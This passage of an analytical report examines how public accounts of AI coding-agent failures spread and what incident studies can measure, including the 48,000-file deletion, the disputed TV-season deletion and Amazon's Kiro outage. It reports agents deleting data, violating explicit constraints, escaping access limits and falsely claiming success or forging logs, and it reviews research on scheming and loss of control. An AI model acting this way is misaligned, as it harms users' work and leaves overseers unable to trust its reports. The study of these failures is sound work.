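The deletion story of late September 2026 began with a Reddit post in which a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The fullest technical account, by Antipov (2026), is in Russian and titled *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48 thousand files").

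The developer had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for trying out repairs. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. According to Antipov's account of the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there, but not the junctions themselves. The log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted.

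InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that this was the last of 11 repair jobs and that the first ten had gone smoothly. The developer had also told the agent not to alter the original working environment, which would make the incident a constraint violation as well as a destructive operation. If the analysis is right, the agent broke the constraint because it did not recognise that the folders were links, not because it decided to override the instruction, and a person who wrote the same script would have lost the same files.

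The explanation is specific enough to test with a spare folder and a junction, and the figures add up. But it all comes from one developer, and Antipov says nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The original post has since disappeared from Reddit, and InternetUA suggests this may be because it included a photograph of a screen.

Reports of the deletion became more certain as the story spread. On 25 September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* used "allegedly" in its headline. Three days later, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which credits TechRadar as its source, stated the deletion as fact. It also called the project's file history unrecoverable. This may be true, because the deletion reached the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its history. InternetUA explains that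 Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and the older copies that Windows sometimes keeps, but neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports whether these helped.

### The lost television season

On the morning of 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due on the channel TV4 in November. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server. Two summaries appeared eight minutes apart. Örn (2026), *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, had a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the whole season, although its text said that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI. Ålandstidningen's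 *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), which used copy from the Swedish news agency TT, put the technical breakdown in the headline. By that afternoon, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claim as disputed.

TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then answered in more detail. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes her, in machine translation, as denying that an "AI agent that acted independently" was at fault. She blamed the "human factor" and "not AI", and said the big problem was a failed backup. She also mentioned that most production companies now use AI. Landymore argued that her statement did not rule out AI involvement, and he was right about the wording, since a person could have made the error while using an AI tool.

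TV4 later issued a broader denial. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on 19 October that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. C21Media reported the same denial in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*. However, TV4 was investigating its own programme, and Priestley's report includes no log or independent finding. Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous. On present evidence, the deletion is confirmed, but the claim that an agent did it is unsupported, and TV4 denies it. The finished edit is gone, but the raw footage survives, and editors are recutting the series for 2027.

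The denial did not spread well. Prada's article of 15 October gives human error as the cause in the line under its headline, but the body tells the story as if an AI had done it. A day later, *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* (Utley, 2026) still led with the original claim. Both Landymore and Prada quote the programme's host, Ahmed Berhan, joking that he always knew AI would be the death of him. Berhan had just heard the news from Aftonbladet, so his joke is an early retelling of the claim and adds no evidence for it.

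### When the user and the tool can both be blamed

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times involves the same ambiguity as Lindqvist's first answer. In February 2026 the newspaper reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let its coding agent Kiro make changes in December, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate an environment. A service that customers use to examine their cloud spending was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and the company argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have produced the same result. It added that the interruption affected one service in one region, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

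Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, so the two sides differ mainly over what to call the cause. Overly broad permissions make a deletion possible but do not explain the decision to delete. If an experienced engineer would have made a small repair instead, the agent's choice mattered; if the engineer would also have rebuilt the environment, Amazon has the better argument. No published evidence shows which the engineer would have done. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation it gave.

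Some reports blame the agent for damage it didn't cause. In spring 2026 a developer filed a public issue reporting that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. The developer later found that the cause was a home-made tool running on the same machine for testing. By then the report had a long discussion thread, in which another user described Claude running the same destructive command several times despite written instructions never to do so. The mistaken report had attracted others that may well be accurate, and anyone who dismissed the whole thread after the correction would have dismissed those too.

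### The verdicts

| Story | Did it happen? | Is the stated mechanism right? | Who or what was responsible? | Was the loss permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military drone, 2023 | No | Plausible in principle, but nobody ran this test | Hamilton, for describing it as a test | Nothing was lost |
| Replit, 2025 | Yes; the vendor agreed | "Panic" is unsupported; the shared live database is a better explanation | The agent, and Replit's lack of separation | No |
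| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Yes | Partly agreed: excessive permissions | Disputed between user and tool | No |
| matplotlib, 2026 | Yes; public records exist | The attack followed a rejection; the operator's part is uncertain | The agent and its operator | No data lost; copies of the attack remain |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | Largely, in Crane's account; wrong in several retellings | The agent, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS | No |
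| 48,000 files, 2026 | Probably; one developer's account | Plausible and testable, but unconfirmed | The agent's script; no current remote copy | Unknown |
| Television season, 2026 | The deletion, yes | No evidence of an agent beyond unnamed sources | Human error, according to TV4 | The edit, yes; the footage, no |

### What drops out and what comes in

The clearest addition in the retellings is remorse. Mallett's headline has the PocketOS agent apologising, but the text he quotes contains only an admission that it "should have asked you first". In the case of the 48,000 files, Antipov and InternetUA quote a message in which the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. That is a useful warning, and apparently a more accurate self-report than Replit's agent gave. Within days, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, had the agent apologising in the headline,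 and ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), a summary of that article, took the apology to suggest "a form of self-awareness".

The motives in these stories have more mixed origins. Smith's agent that goes looking for backups is a late invention, and so is any suggestion that Replit's agent set out to ruin Lemkin. But "panicked" came from the agent's own text, which Lemkin posted at the start. The prediction that explanations favour intention over mundane causes therefore holds for many of these versions, though retellers don't always supply the intention themselves. Often they only have to choose the most quotable line from what the agent wrote. Whether such lines explain anything is discussed with the other popular claims.

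Backups tend to get less attention than they deserve. PocketOS kept its recent ones on the volume that the agent deleted, the developer with the 48,000 files had no current copy elsewhere, and Mastiff's backup failed. Whatever deleted the data, all three lacked a usable recent backup, and the television case may have nothing else in common with the other two. Technical readers did notice the 48,000-file developer's lack of a backup. InternetUA reports that the Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and the main conclusion was that the developer should have used version control with a remote copy before giving an agent access. TechRadar's headline instead quoted advice that people should not let programs run commands on their machines. Taken literally, this would rule out coding agents altogether and still leave the developer with only one copy of the project.

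Retellings do not always lose details, which counts against the prediction of a steady drift towards a simpler moral. SC Media UK's third-hand report still mentioned the Windows junctions in its headline. Mallett named the wrong company but reported the recovery correctly. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by a company that sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that had permission to delete only temporary Office files but instead deleted 15 years of family photographs. It still mentions that their owner got them back through a 30-day retention period on Apple's iCloud.

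Docker loses the detail when it draws its lesson, concluding that these cases are "the same story with different file paths." That is true for some purposes, but the cases call for different precautions. A sandbox that confines an agent to one folder could have protected the photographs, and perhaps the 48,000 files, although Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer. A sandbox alone would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent could read the token in its own working files and the deletion took place on Railway's servers. PocketOS needed a token with narrower powers, or a host that delayed the deletion.

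Lohokare gave Smith a second example, which never made headlines. Someone asked an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key, logged in to a remote server, and copied real customer data, including personal information, to a place where the whole team could see it. It deleted nothing and wrote no confession for anyone to post. Lohokare considers this kind of failure more common, but he sells protection against it and gives no figures.

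## Studies of public posts and issue reports

A few famous incidents cannot show which failures people report most often, so researchers have collected public reports in bulk and sorted them by fixed rules. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched the issue trackers of coding tools and models. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. Yan (2026) reconstructed far fewer cases, but each in detail, in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly on its own tests and on documents from AI companies.

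None of these collections includes the total number of agent runs its cases came from, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates. Their value depends on how the researchers chose the cases, because each selection step can make some failures look more common than others.

### Choosing the cases

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from 13 public repositories. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789 candidates. Three people then read the candidates and confirmed 547. The study defined a safety failure as unintended harm during ordinary work, so it excluded setup errors, feature requests that users had presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no effect beyond the code itself. Al Hasan and Biswas designed the filter to avoid false alarms, even if it missed poorly documented failures, and they don't estimate how many real failures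 the models rejected.

The 13 repositories are less varied than a reader might expect. Several belong to models that people download and run themselves, such as Code Llama and StarCoder, which cannot delete anything unless someone connects them to tools. Every issue that Al Hasan and Biswas cite comes from the Claude Code tracker. They acknowledge that most of the incidents came from a few tools, which they attribute to those tools' popularity. Their results therefore mainly describe complaints from users of one product, mostly made between mid-2025 and January 2026.

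Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained a word that suggested either misbehaviour or shock. The words ranged from "delete" and "lie" to "yikes" and the skull emoji. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, cut these to 183,420. A stronger model then scored the remaining posts, and 895 scored high enough to count. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. The search could have missed posts that described a failure without any of the listed words, such as a log posted with a flat remark that the tests had never run.

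Yan acknowledged that the selection was uneven. A script ranked 1,161 issues about three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) by whether they seemed to describe a consequential action, an expectation about control and an attempt to recover. Well-documented incidents came first in the ranking. Yan assessed 106 issues and reconstructed 30 episodes from 28 of them, then stopped because reconstruction took too long, leaving 510 promising issues unread. Each of the last three batches revealed new kinds of technical fault, so further reading would probably have found more. Yan coded the episodes alone, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and did not do a planned recheck of about a fifth of them.

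METR's catalogue lists 44 incidents in which METR judged that an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. In its own evaluations, METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it included only the most interesting cases.

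Anthropic's products are prominent in the issue trackers and in METR's catalogue, at least partly because Claude Code has a busy public tracker and Anthropic describes individual incidents in its system cards. This prominence doesn't show that its agents misbehave more than others. A company that kept its complaints private and published nothing would hardly appear in these collections, however badly its agents behaved.

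### What the issue trackers contain

Al Hasan and Biswas built a list of 33 types of risk to sort the 547 failures. Two annotators trained on 100 issues and then coded test sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author's coding was almost perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. People can therefore learn to apply the categories consistently, but the users' accounts may still be inaccurate, and the annotators rarely had a record of what the agent had executed.

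One issue could carry several labels. Constraint violations appeared in 221 issues, or 40%, and destructive operations in 134, or about a quarter. In 100 issues, the agent got around an access limit, for example by editing files outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Three labels covered inaccurate self-reports. Unsupported claims to have done something appeared in 86 issues, forged evidence such as an invented log in 53, and overconfident assurances that faulty or unchecked work was sound in 50. Given the possible overlap, between 86 and 189 issues included at least one of the three.

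The prediction that people under-report dull failures may therefore be wrong for issue trackers, or at least weaker there. Users filed roughly as many complaints about false claims as about deletions. But some of the false claims were far from dull. In one case, a user had told an agent to add code without changing what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reverted the change. Users might never have reported a false claim without a crash to draw attention to it.

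Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical, the top two levels of a five-point severity scale. The 150 critical failures caused immediate and irreversible harm, while the 176 high ones were recoverable only with extensive manual work. In one critical failure, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, along with duplicate services, and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for infrastructure that should have cost about $30.

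These figures are weak evidence of how severe a typical failure is. Users are more likely to file an issue when a failure has caused them problems, and the researchers then removed bugs that had no operational impact. Both raise the proportion of serious failures, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that severe and visible failures are over-represented in issue trackers.

Severity ratings also depend on the scale used. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected many similar incidents, including deleted databases and wiped disks, but concluded that most of the harm was limited, minor or easy to reverse. Their scale extends to a global catastrophe, so an incident that ruins a developer's month ranks far below the top. Al Hasan and Biswas put the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code in their highest category.

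More than 65% of the issues arose while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas infer in places that the risk grows with an agent's power to change things. This is plausible, since an agent that only reads files cannot delete them. But they caution that their data cannot show how likely failure is for each kind of task. Bug fixing may account for the most issues just because developers ask for it so often.

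Their analysis of causes is weaker. They attribute 244 of the incidents to "instruction prioritization failure", meaning the model gave the user's restriction less weight than the task. They had to infer this from what users wrote, and in their example, part of the evidence is the agent's own later statement that it had kept trying fixes "without understanding the root cause". Practitioners build folk theories from the same material. Al Hasan and Biswas also examined 15 cases to separate faults in the model from faults in the software around it, and assigned nine to the model and six to the software. They call this result preliminary, and with only 15 cases the true split could easily be the reverse.

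### Failures that researchers were not studying

Al Hasan and Biswas also compared the complaints with academic research. They screened 68,816 papers published at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 185 that reported ways AI-generated code fails. They sorted these into the same categories as the issues.

| Type of failure | Issues (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 2 |
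| Destructive operation | 134 | 0 |
| Getting round an access limit | 100 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Leaked secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Invented software package | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |

Research and user reports differ most strikingly on deletions and invented packages. An invented package is a code library that a model refers to although it does not exist, and it can be dangerous because an attacker who guesses the name can publish malicious code under it. Six papers studied this risk, but only one user issue mentioned it. Users filed 134 issues about destructive operations such as deletions, which none of the 185 papers covered.

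Timing partly explains the gap. For most of the period from 2020 to 2025, coding models only suggested code, and a person decided whether to run it. These models could not delete a database themselves, so researchers studied the problems they could cause, such as insecure code or text copied from their training data. Agents became common late in the period, and conference papers take months to appear, so some of the gap may already have closed.

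Another part of the gap comes from how Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the papers. They list 41 issues and no papers under insecure coding practices, yet they describe extensive research on security flaws in AI-generated code and cite several examples. A zero in their comparison therefore means only that they gave no paper that label, not that nobody had studied the problem. They also searched only conferences, so they would not have counted company documents and evaluations of the kind that METR collects, which do describe agents overstepping their instructions.

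Issue counts can also understate how common a failure is. Only one issue in 547 concerned an invented package, yet Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, whom Al Hasan and Biswas cite, found more than 205,000 different invented package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Users probably report the failure so rarely because a missing package usually causes an error as soon as the code runs. An agent that sees the error can correct itself, and the user then has nothing to report. The few cases that matter, in which an attacker has already published a package under the invented name, may produce no error.

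Al Hasan and Biswas accept that the numbers of papers and issues are not comparable as frequencies. Allocating research effort in proportion to complaints would also be a mistake, because users cannot report problems they don't notice. Still, these caveats don't seem to fully explain the gap between papers and issues on destructive operations. Practitioners had been discussing agents that deleted data since at least the Replit incident of July 2025. Users were reporting harm that nobody had requested, while researchers had mostly tested whether someone could trick or persuade a coding model into causing harm.

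### Scoring screenshots from X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires either an unwanted action or concealment, but not both. An agent that openly deletes the wrong folder against instructions can therefore qualify.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post from 0 to 9, combining how credible the evidence was with how serious the behaviour looked. A post scored 3 if it contained some evidence but an ordinary error explained it at least as well as scheming did. It scored 4 if the behaviour was unusual but the evidence was incomplete or the context unclear. A post needed at least a 5 to count as an incident. For a 5, a transcript or screenshot had to show the behaviour clearly, and an ordinary explanation had to be less plausible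 than scheming-related behaviour, but the evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one (the matplotlib attack) scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 instead of 5 would have reduced the count to 182.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The researchers then tried nine language models on the same posts and chose Claude Opus 4.6, whose agreement with the experts' combined score was 0.77. This is decent evidence that the model ranks posts roughly as an expert would. A combined score is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the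 model did better than the experts.

The check is much weaker evidence that 698 is the right number. The researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, but in the full set only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. When high scores are this rare, even a tiny error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 posts that should have scored lower. That would produce more than 450 false incidents among the 183,420 posts, about half of the 895 that passed. A test on 52 posts that should have scored lower would have an 88% chance of finding no such mistake.

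Screenshots can also be faked. The researchers told the scoring model to give no points to jokes, memes, promotions and posts without a transcript, to mark down posts whose context was unclear, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They also tried to exclude experiments. They regard links to shared chats as safe from doctoring, but agents mostly run outside chat windows, so the evidence about them tends to be a screenshot. The precautions probably remove careless fakes and exaggerations, but someone making a convincing fake would imitate the features that earn a high score.

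The researchers admit that some fakes may remain, and compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Not every report can be verified, but a cluster of similar ones may justify an investigation. The comparison supports using the posts as an early warning more than as a count of incidents, since regulators do not normally treat the number of Yellow Cards as the number of people a medicine has harmed.

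### Retellings in the data

Retellings of one event can also look like many separate events. One story, about an agent that kept clearing out a user's inbox after she had told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first merged posts with similar wording, then merged those about the same product and type of action within 60 days. They also describe a "manual review" of every group of three or more posts, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

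The review fixed some errors, such as the software's grouping together of six people who had lost different data to Claude over more than two months. But it counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, when they contain perhaps one clear new event. Two of the posts describe the deletion of Lemkin's database, which happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Another is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The last two concern a single case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase.

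A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they give famous failures more weight than obscure ones, because a newcomer may post about a famous failure months later and it is then counted again.

### A fivefold rise in incidents

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month of the X study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts with a negative reaction to AI in general rose about 1.3-fold. More talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents, because incidents should then have risen only about as fast as the talk.

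The rise could have other explanations. The use of agents was growing quickly, and several new models and a popular agent framework, OpenClaw, came out during those five months. People who moved from chatbots to agents would also have had better evidence to post, because a log of commands is more convincing than a strange answer. The proportion of screened posts that scored 5 or more did triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention most of these possibilities and do not claim to know which is right. Their statistical tests suggest the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but cannot separate worse behaviour from more use or better evidence.

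Newer figures make a steady climb less likely. Eastern Eye reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this monitoring with UK government money, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. July's count was roughly level with that of the original study's last month, and June's was about half that. Unless the observatory changed its method, the monthly count must have dropped sometime in the spring before it rose again.

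News outlets turned these counts of posts into claims about AI systems themselves. Common Dreams told its readers that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue". The OECD's incident monitor, which gathers its entries from news reports, then listed the observatory's July total as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That entry covers more than 300 entries in the observatory's database, so anyone who adds up both databases will count the same events twice.

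The totals also depend heavily on where researchers look. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection that draws largely on the news, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, ranging from fraud to unfair pricing. The observatory found about twice that many in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news miss most incidents of the kind they study. They are probably right, since few newspapers would report that an agent had edited one person's configuration file. But requiring a screenshot is also a much lower standard for including an incident than requiring a news article.

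In one of the more detailed criticisms of the X study, the journalist Satyen Bordoloi objected that the 183,420 posts were already a collection of strange and worrying cases, and that only about 0.4% of them yielded an incident. He also argued that the word "scheming" implies a hidden intention, when misunderstood instructions, lost context or unclear permissions could explain the same behaviour.

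He is right about the sample, but his percentage has the same flaw as the headlines he was attacking. He took it to mean that AI systems do not scheme 99.6% of the time. The figure is a share of posts, most of which were jokes, complaints or weak evidence, and it would have been different if the researchers had searched for different words. Neither that figure nor 698 is a failure rate. Sampling ordinary chats at random, as he suggested, would come much closer to measuring one.

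Bordoloi's objection to the word is stronger, and the researchers partly concede it. They write that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that the most harmful incidents may come from limited ability. But Bordoloi goes too far in attributing all 698 to failures of capability or permission, because nobody has investigated them all. The distinction matters for prevention because better models might make fewer mistakes without becoming any less likely to conceal them.

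### What users thought they had forbidden

Yan's 30 episodes help explain why constraints fail, which a count of violations does not show. Yan compared what each person relied on with what the software enforced. Users relied on different kinds of protection, including permission rules, written instructions, on-screen labels and the agent's past behavior. They tended to treat all of these as one boundary, although only some could stop an action.

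Only three episodes involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One Gemini CLI user wrote rules that banned dangerous commands and checked that the tool listed all 14 as active. The agent then twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault, in which the program loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands.

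In 17 episodes the control existed and worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In one, a Claude Code user had put safety rules in a subfolder, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a certain tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so the model never received the rules, and a corrupted file spread to the backups before the user noticed.

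Another five users treated a written instruction as if it were enforced. One told Gemini CLI to leave recent notes alone and to list the old ones before deleting them, but lost thousands of current notes. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request was ambiguous. In the last five episodes, the user had not known that the agent or tool could do what it did, such as put a sign-in email address into the project's history.

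The person with the subfolder rules could easily have posted that the agent had ignored its instructions. Many readers would have recognised the complaint, but it would have been wrong, because the rules never reached the agent. Some of the 221 constraint violations that Al Hasan and Biswas counted may have the same explanation, since their label covers any breach of an explicit instruction. They also left out six agent frameworks because the issues there were mostly about the surrounding software. Yan's cases suggest that control often fails in that software.

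Yan's explanations are also better supported than those in most incident reports. In 14 episodes someone had reproduced the fault or tested it in a controlled comparison, and in four more it was confirmed in the code or by a maintainer. The other 12 depend on the user's word. Issue trackers are more useful than X in this respect, because readers on X can argue about a screenshot but usually lack what they would need to reproduce the failure.

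In three episodes, contrary to the usual story, the software blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, yet it could not delete files they had named exactly, because a hidden setting overrode the visible one. Such failures rarely feature in folklore about agents, perhaps because they destroy nothing.

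### When users noticed, and what they changed

No one in Yan's 30 episodes reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five after it but before any further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. Yan's selection criteria help explain the zero. Yan generally included an issue only if the agent seemed to have crossed a boundary or an attempt to stop it had failed, so a user who rejected a dangerous command before it ran would usually not be in the sample. The figures therefore cannot show how many failures people catch in advance.

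Stopping the agent often helped less than users expected. Their attempts to stop it fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. Five users did not try, and the outcome is unclear in three reports. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would also destroy the user's unsaved work. The common advice to watch an agent and interrupt it may therefore be incomplete, since interrupting an agent can lead it to take a new action.

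In the reports that describe what users did next, users relied less on the agent to follow rules and more on protections they could inspect. One added a script that checks every write by a sub-agent (a helper the main agent starts) before it happens. Another moved the rules to a place where the agent would always load them. Others relied on an automatic check to catch a leaked email address, or turned off a feature whose effects they could not predict. One user refused to press a "Continue" button without knowing which old steps it would repeat.

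These changes are sensible, and they match the advice to put firm limits in code instead of in a context file. But the people who made them had suffered a failure and were careful enough to document it. Readers of their reports may have changed nothing. Most of the reports also end with the workaround, so Yan could not tell whether the new habits lasted.

### What public reports can and cannot establish

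One good report is enough to show that a failure can happen. Once a contributor had reproduced the Gemini CLI fault, it was clear that an active rule might fail to block a command. Reports can also show what a failure looks like to the user, including the false message or misleading label that delayed its discovery. They also record what people expected, which a log of commands usually cannot, because the user may never have stated it.

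They cannot establish how often failures happen. The number of incidents in a collection depends on several things that roughly multiply together:

incidents counted = sessions × failure rate × chance that a user posts × chance that researchers include the post

Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of sessions triples and users become 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure. The number of posts about failures then rises 4.8-fold, close to the increase on X, even though the failure rate per session has not changed. A real rise in the failure rate could produce the same increase in posts.

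Comparing two kinds of failure within one collection avoids part of the difficulty, because the number of sessions is the same for both. But users may be more likely to report one kind than the other, and the size of any such difference is unknown. Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 issues with destructive operations and 86 with unsupported claims, but unsupported claims could still be many times more common in use. Settling this requires session logs, which include the sessions that nobody posted about.

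A lack of reports is even harder to interpret. METR warns it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to disclose. The overpriced cloud database ran for six months before its owner saw the bill, so no collection of public reports could have included it until then.

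## How often agents fail in recorded use, and how public reports compare

Session logs contain the messages between a user and an agent, and usually the commands the agent ran. Unlike public reports, they can provide the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, across 1,639 code repositories, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Of these, 14,789 came from public projects whose developers used SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as text files inside the project. The other 5,785 came from the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors had installed a tool that logs coding agents. All these developers chose to make their logs public. They are probably early adopters, and the sample largely misses private company projects.

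### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They call each such failure an episode. In one episode, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent instead made more memes load as the reader scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. On a second pass it rejected nearly half, often because the alleged failure depended on something the log did not show, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 full sessions and rated the completeness of the model's findings at an average of 1.77 out of 2. The count is therefore fairly reliable for failures that developers complained about, but it leaves out those they fixed without comment or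 never noticed.

The episodes fall into seven kinds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one episode can belong to several kinds.

| Failure | All episodes | Agents in code editors | Agents in terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
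| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Action beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Many of the constraint violations would make poor stories. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list, or turned a one-column database change into a full migration. The inaccurate self-reports were mostly premature claims of success. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported all ten parts complete, but the developer immediately hit an error caused by a missing database column.

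These two failures make up similar shares of the public reports. Al Hasan and Biswas found constraint violations in 40% of their 547 confirmed issues and some form of inaccurate self-report in 16% to 35%. This further weakens the prediction that people under-report dull failures, at least for issue trackers. However, both sources miss failures that nobody noticed.

### Fewer failures per message, but a different mix

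The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. Because the total fell, the growing share of constraint violations does not mean that agents broke instructions more often per message.

The fall may also overstate how much agents improved. Terminal agents became more common in the later months, and their sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in code editors. The shift towards terminals could therefore have lowered the overall rate even if neither type of agent had improved.

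Tang and colleagues repeated their analysis of how the mix of failures changed, this time for each setting separately. The share of constraint violations rose clearly in both settings. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was large enough to rule out chance. The logs thus support the complaint that ignored instructions are a growing share of failures, and more weakly support the same complaint about false claims.

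### Eleven cases of lasting damage

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In another 8.44%, the failure did easily reversible damage to the project or a connected system. The model labelled the damage in 11 episodes, or 0.07%, as hard to reverse.

In one of the 11 cases, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent edited the configuration for Amazon Cognito, which stores user accounts, in a way that replaced the existing store. According to the developer, this destroyed user data, and the agent's next set of changes would have deleted the store again. In other cases, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation, rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work, or downgraded essential packages in a setup for training a model. Five of the 11 cases affected systems outside the project.

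The severity labels are the weakest part of the study. Two researchers labelled 100 random episodes and then settled their disagreements, and the model's severity labels matched their final answers on only 64. The judgement is hard for people too, as the researchers had initially agreed on only 71. The model's errors probably make the failures look milder than they were. If it labelled about 90 of the 100 episodes "effort or trust only", as it did in the full set, at least 26 of those labels must have been wrong, because the other ten could account for at most ten of the 36 errors. The true share of "effort or trust only" episodes might then be nearer 65% than 90%.

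This check provides almost no information about the 11 worst cases, because a random sample of 100 episodes has a 93% chance of containing none that the model would label hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues also ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 sessions. It found 362 episodes, and they report only that hard-to-reverse cases stayed "below 2%", which could mean as many as seven. The main result would predict about one case in every four samples of that size, so the figure of 11 could be far too low.

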